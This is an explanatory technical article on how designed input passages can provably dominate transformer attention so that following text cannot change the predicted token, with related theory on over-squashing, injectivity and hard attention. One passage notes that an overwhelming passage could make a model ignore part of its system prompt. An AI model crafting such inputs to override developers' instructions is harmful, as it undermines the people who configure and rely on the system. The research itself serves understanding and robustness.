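# Inputs that provably overwhelm transformer attention

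## How an input can take most of a model's attention

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of small units called tokens and predict the next token. Attention is the operation through which one token affects what the network computes for another. For each token, attention divides a fixed total weight among that token and the ones before it, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the rest. A long enough or suitably chosen passage can therefore leave the remaining text with almost no effect on the prediction.

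*Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) calls a model "overwhelmed" by a passage when the predicted next token stays the same whatever short text follows the passage. Such a model gives wrong answers wherever the added text matters, for instance when it contains the bug that a programmer wants found. The paper also points out that an overwhelming passage could make a model ignore part of its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. It divides the input into a fixed string (the designed passage), a free string (which may take any value in a stated set), and a query token (the last token, from whose position the model predicts the next one).

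### The parts of a transformer

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The original transformer, built for translation and described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), used embeddings of 512 numbers.

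The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a running sum, called the residual stream, in which each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it to that vector. A layer has two parts, an attention part and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so in a standard transformer the free string can affect the prediction only through attention.

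Most current models apply layer normalisation before each of the two parts. In the standard form, given in Xiang's *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), this step subtracts the average of a vector's own numbers and rescales the result to a set length. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. Stambler and colleagues' formula instead averages each coordinate across all the tokens of the input, which gives the free string a second way to affect the query token.

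Attention itself starts from three vectors at each position, which the model obtains by multiplying the normalised vector by three learned matrices. They are the query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$. The attention score of position $j$ for position $i$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the key's length $d_k$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

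$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j .$$

Many papers call the scores $s_{ij}$ "logits", a word that also has another use, described below. Only differences between scores affect the weights, because adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. A token that scores 1 higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 5 higher gets about 148 times.

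The sums stop at $m = i$ because causal masking sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. If the input is a fixed string followed by a free string and then a query token, the vectors of the fixed tokens are therefore the same for every free string, at every layer. Positional encoding supplies the order of the tokens, which the dot product alone would ignore. Vaswani and colleagues added sines and cosines to the embeddings. Many later models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content.

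A layer runs several copies of this operation in parallel, called attention heads. Each head has its own matrices, and its attention weights sum to one. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector at the query token into logits, one number for each entry in the vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit. Under sampling, it applies softmax to the logits to get probabilities and draws a token at random from them. This difference matters for any guarantee that the output stays the same, because a small shift in the logits changes the sampling probabilities but doesn't change the greedy choice as long as the same token has the highest logit. Stambler and colleagues use greedy decoding.

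### A limit on the free string's share

The attention share of a group of tokens is the sum of the weights they receive from one query. Whether a fixed string can dominate a head depends on the largest share any free string could get in that head, and a short calculation gives a limit on that share.

Let $m$ be the lowest score that the query token gives to any of the $n_{fix}$ fixed tokens, and suppose that none of the $n_{free}$ free tokens can score above $m + D$. Each fixed token then adds at least $e^m$ to the denominator of the softmax, and each free token adds at most $e^{m+D}$. A fraction of the form $A/(A+B)$ grows with $A$ and shrinks with $B$, so the free string's share is greatest when its own total is as large as possible and the fixed total as small as possible:

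$$\text{free share} \;\le\; \frac{n_{free}\, e^{m+D}}{n_{fix}\, e^{m} + n_{free}\, e^{m+D}} \;=\; \frac{n_{free}\, e^{D}}{n_{fix} + n_{free}\, e^{D}} .$$

The query token also gives some weight to itself. Leaving that weight out is safe because adding a positive term to the denominator can only reduce the free string's share.

With 30 free tokens and 3,000 fixed ones, the limit behaves as follows.

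| $D$ | $e^D$ | Largest possible share of the 30 free tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05% |
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 4.6 | about 100 | 50% |
| 17 | about 24 million | over 99.99% |

At $D = 0$, with all scores equal, the share is the free string's proportion of the length, 30 tokens in 3,030. If $D$ is negative, every free token scores below every fixed one. At $D = 17$ the inequality still holds but gives no useful limit. The examples use 2 and 17 because these values are close to the typical gaps between highest and lowest score that Xiang measured in the early layers of one small model before and after training.

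That gap, the score spread, is the largest value $D$ can take, and using it in place of $D$ can be very pessimistic. Suppose that 2,999 of the fixed tokens score 0, one scores −15, and all the free tokens score 2. The single low token raises $D$ from 2 to 17 and the inequality becomes useless, even though the free string's actual share is still 7%. Stambler and colleagues keep one such token from having much effect by computing separate upper and lower limits for the score at each position. They add up the exponentials of the upper limits over the free positions and of the lower limits over the fixed positions, counting the query token among the fixed ones, and put the two totals into the same fraction.

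The same inequality appears in research on a more ordinary problem, which is that instructions fade in long outputs. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied short prefixes that steer the sentiment or topic of generated text. In this case, the prefix loses its share of attention as the model's own output accumulates. Their version of the inequality replaces $e^D$ with a limit on the ratio between the average exponentiated scores of the two groups, a weaker requirement because it tolerates individual outliers. When they measured the prefix's share during generation, it closely fitted a curve proportional to one over the length, with a constant offset.

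### By number or by score

The free string's share can be reduced by adding fixed tokens or by choosing fixed tokens that score higher, which lowers $D$. While the share is small, doubling $n_{fix}$ roughly halves it, and so does lowering $D$ by 0.7. Lowering $D$ by 4.6 has the same effect as making the fixed string 100 times longer. If each fixed token outscored every free token by 4.6, a fixed string of only 30 tokens would limit 30 free tokens to 1% of the attention.

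Where possible, raising an input's scores takes attention with fewer tokens than adding more text, but scores have a maximum. Xiang shows that layer normalisation bounds the length of every vector entering the attention part, so the model's weight matrices limit the size of any score, whatever the tokens. The attention formula doesn't limit the number of tokens, so enough of them eventually outweigh any fixed score advantage. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that a few tokens can keep a constant share under softmax only if their score advantage grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Yang and colleagues use this relation as a remedy, adding a bonus to the prefix's scores that grows with the logarithm of the length. If scores are otherwise equal, a bonus of $\ln(l/l_{pre})$, where $l$ is the total length and $l_{pre}$ the prefix's, keeps about half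 of the attention on the prefix however long the text becomes.

Trained models already contain an extreme case of a token that dominates by score, called an attention sink. This token, usually the first in the text, receives a large part of the attention although it carries little meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that the first token receives almost 80% of the attention for a typical prompt in Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta. To take 80% against 3,000 other tokens with equal scores, a single token needs a score about 9.4 higher than theirs. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's score is high because its key vector, though unusually short, points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which makes their dot product large.

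Sinks also show why a token's share of attention doesn't measure its influence. A head outputs the sum of the tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. In one head of Google's Gemma 7B that Barbero and colleagues examined, the sink had the smallest value vector of all the tokens. The head put most of its weight on the sink, so it added very little to the residual stream. In such a head, a free string with 1% of the weight could matter a good deal if its value vectors were large. Any proof that the free string has no effect must therefore limit the size of the value vectors as well as the share of attention.

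### Three patterns under one name

"Saturation" can refer to three different patterns of attention weights, and the inequality above bears directly on only one of them.

In the narrowest sense of the term, the softmax saturates when one token receives nearly all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues divided scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to guard against this. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries, scores typically have a magnitude of around 8. They suspected that gaps that wide between scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients, which training uses to adjust the model, are extremely small. In the limit, this becomes hard attention, in which the top-scoring token has a weight of exactly one.

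A group of tokens can also receive nearly all the attention weight when each token receives very little. In the example with equal scores, the 3,000 fixed tokens together receive 99% of the weight, or about 0.03% each. Whether the fixed string overwhelms attention depends on this total, however it is distributed among the string's tokens.

The remaining pattern is dispersion, in which attention weight spreads so thin that no single token matters. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that with $n$ tokens and a gap of $\delta$ between the highest and lowest attention scores, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$. With 3,030 tokens and a gap of 2, for example, no token can receive more than about 0.24% of the attention. If the gap stays bounded while the text grows, every weight goes to zero.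 They also trained a small model with one attention head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp at first but became more even on larger sets.

Dispersion and group dominance often occur together, as in the example with equal scores, but dispersion alone does not overwhelm a model. If the free string makes up half of a long text and attention is spread evenly, the free tokens contribute half of the resulting average, so changing all of them can change it a great deal.

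All three patterns are separate from the limits set by the context window and computing time. A context window is the maximum number of tokens that a model can take in, and text beyond it has no effect because the model never processes it. The 3,031 tokens of the worked example would fill about 0.3% of a window of one million. The work in a standard attention layer grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples the work, but a faster computer would produce the same attention weights. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, also list computing time and dilution as separate pressures that grow with length.

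However, efforts to make attention more efficient affect where the formula applies. Linear attention replaces the softmax with a running memory of fixed size, so the inequality does not cover it. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) reports that recent frontier models with linear attention mix it either with a few softmax layers or with sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent tokens. Rizwan and colleagues give the example of Kimi K3, in which 69 of 93 layers are linear. The inequality holds for the softmax layers of such a hybrid, and it holds for a sliding window if only the fixed tokens still inside the window are counted. Some designs change the softmax itself. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) examines one that adds a learned constant to the denominator, so that the weights on the tokens sum to less than one. The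 limit on the free string's share still holds, because a larger denominator only lowers that share, but the fixed string no longer receives everything that the free string loses.

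## What it means for a model to be overwhelmed

The definition that Stambler and colleagues give applies to one trained model, one fixed string $s$, one query token $q$ and a maximum length $n_{free}$. The model is overwhelmed by $s$ if it predicts the same next token after $s + t + q$ for every free string $t$ of up to $n_{free}$ tokens. If $M$ stands for the token that greedy decoding picks, the condition is

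$$M(s+t+q) = M(s+t'+q) \quad \text{for all } t, t' \text{ of length at most } n_{free}.$$

Testing can't prove that a model is overwhelmed, because even millions of trials with the same prediction cover only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{141}$ free strings of 30 tokens. Two of them with different predictions are enough to refute the claim.

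A model that is overwhelmed for 30 free tokens is also overwhelmed for any smaller number. Adding 10 tokens to the end of $s$ leaves the model overwhelmed for at least 20 free tokens, because those 10 tokens followed by any 20 others form one of the original 30-token free strings. The paper's formal theorems are slightly narrower than the definition because they fix the total number of tokens, so each theorem covers free strings of one exact length. Covering every length up to 30 requires a proof for each length and a check that the predicted token is the same in all of them.

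The final token stays fixed because the logits come from its vector and the attention scores depend on its query. If it could vary, the prediction would change because the likely next words after "New" differ from those after "the", however much text comes before. This restriction matters little in a chat system, where the software usually ends each prompt with the same marker to open the model's turn. However, a proof for one final token doesn't establish the result for another.

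### The margin criterion

Stambler and colleagues prove that a model is overwhelmed by comparing its worst-case deviation $W$ with a margin $\mu$. The worst-case deviation is the largest difference in any single logit between two allowed inputs. The margin is the highest logit minus the second highest for one particular free string. If $W$ is less than $\mu/2$, the model predicts the same token for every free string.

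To see why, let $k$ be the top token for the free string $t$, and let $j$ be any other token. Replacing $t$ with $t'$ lowers the logit of $k$ by at most $W$ and raises the logit of $j$ by at most $W$. Writing $z$ for the logits,

$$z_k(t') - z_j(t') \;\ge\; \big(z_k(t) - W\big) - \big(z_j(t) + W\big) \;\ge\; \mu - 2W \;>\; 0,$$

so $k$ still has the highest logit.

Suppose the two highest logits are 7 and 4, which gives a margin of 3. If no logit can move by more than 1.4, the top one stays at 5.6 or above and all the others stay at 5.4 or below. If logits can move by 1.5, the top two could tie at 5.5, and with any larger movement their order could change. One run of the model is enough to measure the margin, because $W$ already covers every pair of free strings. Almost all the work is in finding an upper bound on $W$.

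The criterion can also fail for a model that is overwhelmed. If changing the free string raises every logit by 10, $W$ is at least 10, but the order of the tokens stays the same. Limiting the change in the differences between logits would avoid this problem. The top token stays the same as long as its lead over every other token shrinks by less than the full margin.

Rounding in computer arithmetic, for example, moves every logit a little. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared two 16-bit number formats in the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama. Switching formats moved a typical logit by about 0.026, while the margin at the first generated token averaged 0.70. The first token was the same in all 100 measurements. The shift and the margin are averages, so they make this result unsurprising but don't prove it for any given prompt.

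When the top two logits are nearly equal, rounding can decide the output. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that changing the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, changed the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs in bfloat16 and for none in 32-bit arithmetic. Batch size should make no difference, but bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with only between two and three significant digits. The margin between the top two logits can even be exactly zero, because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two close logits can round to the same value. For this reason, *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) computes the final logits in 32 bits for all its work on margins.

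A guarantee for a model as it actually runs must therefore allow for rounding. If rounding moves each logit by at most $\varepsilon$, the condition becomes $W + \varepsilon < \mu/2$. In the example with $W = 1.4$, the rounding error $\varepsilon$ must be less than 0.1.

### What the criterion gives under sampling

Sampling picks token $i$ with probability $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. If no logit moves by more than $W$, the numerator changes by a factor of at most $e^W$, and so does the denominator. At worst they move in opposite directions, so each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2W}$.

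The table applies this to the logits 7 and 4, assuming a vocabulary of only two tokens. The lower-scoring token starts with a probability of 4.7%.

| $W$ | Same token under greedy decoding? | Limit on the factor, $e^{2W}$ | Possible probability of the lower-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | yes | 1.02 | 4.7% to 4.8% |
| 0.1 | yes | 1.22 | 3.9% to 5.7% |
| 1 | yes | 7.4 | 0.7% to 27% |
| 1.4 | yes | 16 | 0.3% to 45% |
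| 1.6 | not guaranteed | 25 | 0.2% to 55% |

At $W = 1.4$, the greedy output can't change, but a sampling model might pick the other token anywhere from almost never to nearly half the time. A useful guarantee for sampling therefore needs a far smaller $W$ than the margin criterion does. The per-token factors multiply over a longer output. If $W$ is 0.05 at every step, the probability of a particular 20-token continuation can change by a factor of up to $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Sampling at a temperature $T$ divides the logits by $T$, which changes the limit for one token to $e^{2W/T}$, so the guarantee is weaker at low temperatures.

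### When being overwhelmed is a failure

The definition concerns the model's output, not its attention weights. A model that predicts "the" after every input is overwhelmed by every fixed string, including an empty one, even if its attention heads put all their weight on the free string.

A model can also be overwhelmed when it is behaving correctly. Suppose the fixed string asks for the capital of France and tells the model to disregard anything that follows. A good model answers "Paris" whatever the next 30 tokens are, so it counts as overwhelmed. A developer might well welcome a proof that no 30 tokens added to the string could change the answer.

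Parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, is at the opposite extreme. It is hard for transformers in general. Changing any one symbol changes the right answer, so a model that ignores even one symbol cannot compute parity. Exactly half of the strings of a given length have odd parity, so an overwhelmed model, which gives every string of that length the same answer, is right at most half the time.

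If the right answer differs between two allowed free strings, an overwhelmed model must get at least one of them wrong. If the right answer is the same for all of them, the model is either always right or always wrong, and no added text of the permitted length can correct a wrong answer. Stambler and colleagues suggest using this to prove limits on prompt engineering, the search for instructions that improve a model's answers. The instructions would be the free string, and the problem's data would be the fixed string. A proof that the data overwhelm the model would then show that no instructions up to a certain length could make it compute parity.

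A model that is not overwhelmed may still be very poor at the task. For example, a model that gave the same output for every free string but one would not meet the definition, but it would still get about half of all parity questions wrong.

### Over-squashing and representational collapse

The idea of overwhelming grew out of earlier work on how transformers lose information. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved two results about the final vector at the last token.

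The first result, called representational collapse, compares a sequence of $n$ tokens with the same sequence after its last token has been repeated once. As $n$ grows, the final vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close. With equal attention scores and $n = 1{,}000$, the repetition raises the last token's share of attention from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,001, which changes the weighted average by only about 0.1%. The proof shows that this difference stays small through each later layer. At some length, the difference falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, and the model can no longer count both sequences correctly.

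The repetition makes both sequences end in the same token. Without it, the residual stream would carry the difference between their last tokens directly to the output. Stambler and colleagues hold the query token fixed for the same reason.

The theorem also assumes that the token vectors are bounded and that the effect of positional encoding fades to zero with distance. Rotary encoding doesn't always meet the second condition, though the paper's experiments with it showed the same convergence. The paper also gives a case in which attention patterns remain different at any length. If the scores alternate between 1 and 0 in one sequence and between 0 and 1 in the other, the absolute differences between the two sets of weights add up to about 0.92.

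Barbero and colleagues' other theorem concerns over-squashing, a term from research on graph neural networks, which pass information between the connected nodes of a graph. In a transformer, it means that the final vector becomes insensitive to some input tokens. They measure sensitivity by the derivative of the final vector with respect to one token's embedding. The upper limit on this derivative is a sum over all the paths by which the token can reach the last position through the layers, each weighted by the product of the attention weights along it. Under causal masking, paths only run forward, so early tokens have more of them. In a two-layer model with five tokens, the first token has five paths to the last position and the last token has one.

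This limit depends on replacing layer normalisation with constants and treating the attention weights as independent of the input. The second simplification matters a lot for designed inputs, because a free token could gain attention by changing those weights. A derivative also describes very small changes to an embedding, whereas replacing one token with another is a large change. The theorem therefore shows how information can fade, but it can't be used to prove that a prediction stays the same.

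In experiments on Google's 2024 models, researchers gave Gemini 1.5 a long run of ones followed by a single zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit, or when ones and zeros alternated. A hint that the answer was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably. Being overwhelmed is a much stronger condition than failing this test, because it rules out any such help from text in the free part of the input.

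In counting tasks, Gemini often answered 100 whatever the true number, which suggested that it was estimating. Gemma 7B is an open model, so the researchers could measure its final vectors directly. At about 50 tokens, the difference between the vectors for a sequence of ones and for the same sequence with an extra one was close to the limit of machine precision. The vectors converged more slowly with varied digits, and a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

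Representational collapse and overwhelming don't imply each other. Collapse concerns particular pairs of sequences, so other free strings may still change the prediction. A model can also be overwhelmed while its final vectors stay far apart, as long as the same token always scores highest. Collapse describes what happens as length grows without bound, while overwhelming is a property of one trained model and an input of a specific size.

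Researchers do not use the terms consistently. Stambler and colleagues describe over-squashing in graph networks as different nodes growing more similar with each added layer. Arroyo, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Over-smoothing and Over-squashing*, call that over-smoothing and relate it to the number of layers. They use over-squashing to mean difficulty passing information between distant nodes, and they treat representational collapse as its counterpart in transformers.

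### Different internal states, same prediction

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it never gives two different prompts the same final vector. At first, this seems to contradict everything above.

For any two different prompts, the proof treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing in such a set. The function isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the two prompts, for example by making a head attend almost entirely to the first token where they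 differ. Since the vocabulary and the context window are finite, there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the weights that fail to separate at least one pair still form a set of measure zero. The proof also shows that a step of gradient descent can't move a continuous distribution of weights onto such a set, so different prompts still almost surely have different final vectors after any finite amount of training.

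The theorem assumes exact real numbers and smooth components. It can fail if someone chooses the weights by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. To test it, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of several models and found no two the same. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart. They then took the 10 prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again no two vectors were the same.

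None of this conflicts with overwhelming, because predicting a token discards most of what the final vector contains. If one free string gives logits of 7 and 4 and another gives 7.003 and 3.998, the internal states differ but the predicted token is the same. Some free strings must lead to the same prediction, since there are $10^{141}$ of them and only 50,000 tokens. Injectivity guarantees that their final vectors differ, but it sets no minimum distance between them. The margin criterion only requires the resulting changes in the logits to be small.

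The same argument extends to next-token probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different prompts almost surely give different distributions. So in exact arithmetic, a sampling model is almost never completely insensitive to the free string. At best, one can hope to prove a limit on how much the probabilities change, such as the factor $e^{2W}$.

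Representational collapse is also compatible with injectivity, since vectors can come arbitrarily close without being equal. The experiments gave different results because they used different inputs. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance between prompts rose with length and then levelled off, but their prompts came from ordinary text and code rather than long runs of one digit.

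### Injectivity with rounded numbers

Computers round numbers, which can make close vectors identical. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows how much rounding is safe for a given set of prompts. If the closest two vectors are a distance $m$ apart, all the vectors stay distinct as long as rounding moves each one by less than $m/2$. As with the margin criterion, this is because two points can't meet if each moves less than half the distance between them.

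von Strauss then took the internal vectors of several Llama and Qwen models and rounded them. There were no collisions at 16 or 8 bits. At 4 bits, which leaves at most 16 possible values for each number, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but rounding the weights is a different operation. It produces a slightly different model that can still compute finely graded vectors, whereas rounding the vectors themselves merges any that are close enough.

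For some inputs, rounding causes collisions whatever the weights. Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*, consider transformers without positional encoding that add numbers strictly from left to right. The input starts with a long run of one token followed by a long run of another. Replacing the last token of the first run with the token of the second leaves the output unchanged at every other position. This is because a running total eventually becomes so large that adding the same small number again rounds back to the same total.

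The two runs must together contain at least $9 \times 2^p$ tokens, where $p$ is the number of binary digits that the format stores after the point. This is 36 tokens in a coarse 8-bit format, 1,152 in bfloat16 and about 75 million in 32-bit arithmetic. These figures don't transfer directly to working systems, which use positional information and usually add numbers in blocks, often at higher precision. Park and colleagues also prove that adding a nonzero position vector in floating-point arithmetic can make two different numbers equal. But their proof covers all the numbers that a format can represent, and a model's vocabulary uses only a few of them as embeddings.

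The sampled evidence therefore suggests that collisions are rare for ordinary text at 8 bits or more, even though exact injectivity can fail on a real machine. An overwhelmed model may well predict the same token for every free string while its final vector still holds enough information to identify the whole string. That information can matter later in the answer. Once the model adds its predicted token, that token becomes the last one, and the original definition doesn't cover what comes after it.

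## Capturing hard attention by fixing a few tokens

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first proof that fixed tokens can make a transformer ignore most of its input, about six years before the term "overwhelmed" appeared. It studies transformers with hard attention, in which each query reads only the token with the highest score, or the earliest such token if several tie. The input is a string of $n$ zeros and ones with an end marker, and the model answers yes or no at the marker.

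The theorem holds for any hard-attention transformer and any fraction $C$ below 1. It states that one can fix some of the input tokens so that, for every sufficiently large input length $n$, at least $Cn$ tokens stay free and the output depends on at most $c$ of them, where $c$ doesn't grow with $n$. With $C = 0.99$, one fixes at most 1% of the tokens, and at most $c$ of the rest can affect the output. The proof works for weights of any size and arithmetic of any precision, but it requires the numbers of layers and heads to stay the same as the input grows.

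Stambler and colleagues' definition requires the fixed tokens to form one block at the start, whereas Hahn's allows them anywhere. It also lets no free token change the prediction. Fixing the $c$ free tokens that can still change the prediction under Hahn's definition removes this second difference, and their share of the input shrinks toward zero as the input grows.

The technique of fixing part of the input comes from the theory of circuits, where Furst, Saxe and Sipser used it in 1984 to prove that circuits of bounded depth and polynomial size can't compute parity. Their way of choosing which positions to fix doesn't seem to carry over to networks that compute with real numbers, so Hahn found another.

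### Winning the attention layer by layer

Suppose a two-layer model with one head per layer reads a million bits. In the first layer, each position attends to the nearest 1 before it and records the distance to that 1. In the second, the end marker attends to the position with the largest recorded distance. If no bits are fixed, any bit could affect the output.

Now suppose we fix a 1 at positions 1, 101, 201 and so on. Every first-layer head then reaches a fixed 1 within 100 positions, so each first-layer vector depends on at most 99 free bits. This fixes 10,000 tokens, or 1% of the input.

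In the second layer, no recorded distance can now exceed 100. Fixing positions 2 to 100 at 0 makes position 101 record exactly 100. It is the earliest position that can reach this value, so every tie resolves to it, and the end marker attends to it whatever the free bits are. The marker's own first-layer vector still depends on the last 99 bits and reaches the output through the residual stream, but the other 989,802 free bits have no effect. A longer input would need proportionally more positions fixed at 1, but still only 99 fixed at 0.

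The example is easy because all the heads in a layer respond to the same tokens. In general, the head at one position might give its highest score to a 1 at position 50, while the head at another position gives its highest score to a 0 there. Hahn's proof handles such conflicts in three stages.

The proof first fixes any token that affects a very large number of vectors. There can't be many of these, because each vector depends on a bounded number of tokens. Next, for every head at every position, it ranks the other positions by the highest score each could reach. Once a position is fixed at its highest score, the head can only read that position or one ranked above it. The proof picks $k$ candidates near the top of each ranking and directly fixes any that appear in too many rankings.

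The last stage fixes some of the remaining tokens at random. Suppose it fixes 1% of them, half to 0 and half to 1, and each candidate needs one particular bit to reach its highest score. Each candidate then has a 0.5% chance of getting that bit. For a head with 2,000 independent candidates, the chance that none of them gets the bit it needs is about 1 in 23,000, so about 44 in a million such heads would still fail. The Lovász local lemma guarantees that some outcome avoids every failure if each failure is unlikely enough and depends on only a bounded number of others. A suitable choice of tokens therefore exists, though the proof doesn't construct it.

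Each first-layer vector depends on a bounded number of free tokens, so these vectors can serve as the input to a model with one layer fewer, and the same argument applies again. If each vector depends on $c$ tokens before a step, it can depend on up to $c(2^c kH + 1)$ afterwards, where $H$ is the number of heads. For one head and $k = 10$, which is too small for the proof to work, two steps raise the bound from 1 to 21 and then to about 440 million. The theorem therefore gives no useful limit for inputs of ordinary length. Hahn notes that for any given length, one can build a transformer that handles every input up to that length correctly.

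### Why this rules out parity and matched brackets

By the theorem, a long enough input has unfixed bits that don't affect the model's output. Flipping one of these bits changes the parity but not the output, so the model is wrong on one of the two strings.

For matched brackets, Hahn fixes the first 20% of the string as opening brackets and the last 20% as closing ones, then uses the theorem to fix at most another 10%. At least half of the string remains free, which is enough to balance the brackets. Reversing one free bracket then breaks the balance, but the model's answer stays the same for all but $c$ of the free brackets.

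The argument fails for checking whether a string consists entirely of ones, which a hard-attention model can do with one head that reads a 0 if there is one. Fixed tokens can capture this head too, but a single fixed 0 already determines the answer, so the model can ignore the other tokens and still be correct. The method therefore works only for functions whose value cannot be determined by fixing a small fraction of the tokens. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) recounts that Hao and colleagues later strengthened the result by proving that every function a hard-attention transformer of this kind computes also has circuits of bounded depth and polynomial size.

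### With softmax, a small effect instead of none

Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so fixed tokens can't completely exclude the others. For softmax, Hahn proves the weaker result that changing one token other than the last moves the final vector by at most $K/n$, where $K$ depends on the model's weights and number of layers but not on $n$.

The proof starts from dispersion, which means that with bounded scores, no token's attention weight can exceed a constant divided by $n$. Changing one token therefore moves the first-layer vectors at other positions by order $1/n$. In the next layer, the changed token's weight is again of order $1/n$, and the other vectors in each weighted average have moved by order $1/n$, so the average moves by that order too. Further layers increase the constant but not the order.

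The constant $K$ can be large. Hahn's formula for two layers gives a value of about 124,000 times the distance between the two tokens' embeddings, assuming one head, scores between −1 and 1, and a feed-forward network that never increases distances.

The result is weaker than the hard-attention theorem partly because it covers only one token at a time. Changing $m$ tokens can move the output $m$ times as far, so there is no useful limit when $m$ is a fixed fraction of the input. A small change in the output can also be enough to change the answer. Flipping one bit changes a string's parity, so the model's margin must shrink at least as fast as $1/n$, but the margin could still have the right sign for every string. Hahn could therefore prove only that the model's predicted probabilities approach chance level as the strings grow. Proving limits on accuracy as strong as those for hard attention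 would settle a major open problem in computational complexity.

Hahn's result also applies only to encoders, in which every token can attend to the whole input. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for causal masking.

### A transformer that computes parity

*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) shows that a two-layer softmax transformer can correctly compute the parity of every string, regardless of length.

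The first layer spreads attention evenly, so its output contains $k/n$, the proportion of ones. Each position's vector also contains $i/n$, where $i$ is the position's number, and the feed-forward network uses the two values to mark the position where $i = k$. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and another attends more to even ones. The difference between their outputs at the marked position shows whether $k$ is odd. The first step depends on averaging over many tokens, which hard attention can't do, so the construction doesn't contradict Hahn's theorem.

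It is also consistent with the softmax result, because the margin is tiny. When $n$ is even, the output is a single logit of size $2\tanh(a)/n^2$, where $a$ is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. At 1,000 tokens, the logit is at most 0.000002 in size, so the model gives the right answer a probability of at most 0.5000005.

Layer normalisation can remove this weakness. It divides a vector by $\sqrt{\text{variance} + \varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small stabilising constant. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that turns the logit $s$ into the vector $(s, -s, 0, \dots, 0)$. If $\varepsilon = 0$, normalisation stretches this vector to the same length however small $s$ is, so the model can be made arbitrarily confident. Hahn's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch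 the distance between two inputs. Actual implementations set $\varepsilon$ above zero, which makes the constant finite, so Hahn's limit applies again. With the common value of $10^{-5}$, normalisation can enlarge $s$ by a factor of at most 316, which raises 0.000002 to about 0.0006.

Another objection is that the construction's position vectors depend on the input's total length. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) avoids this with three layers and no layer normalisation, but every token must attend to the whole input. A newer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues has four layers and also works with causal masking.

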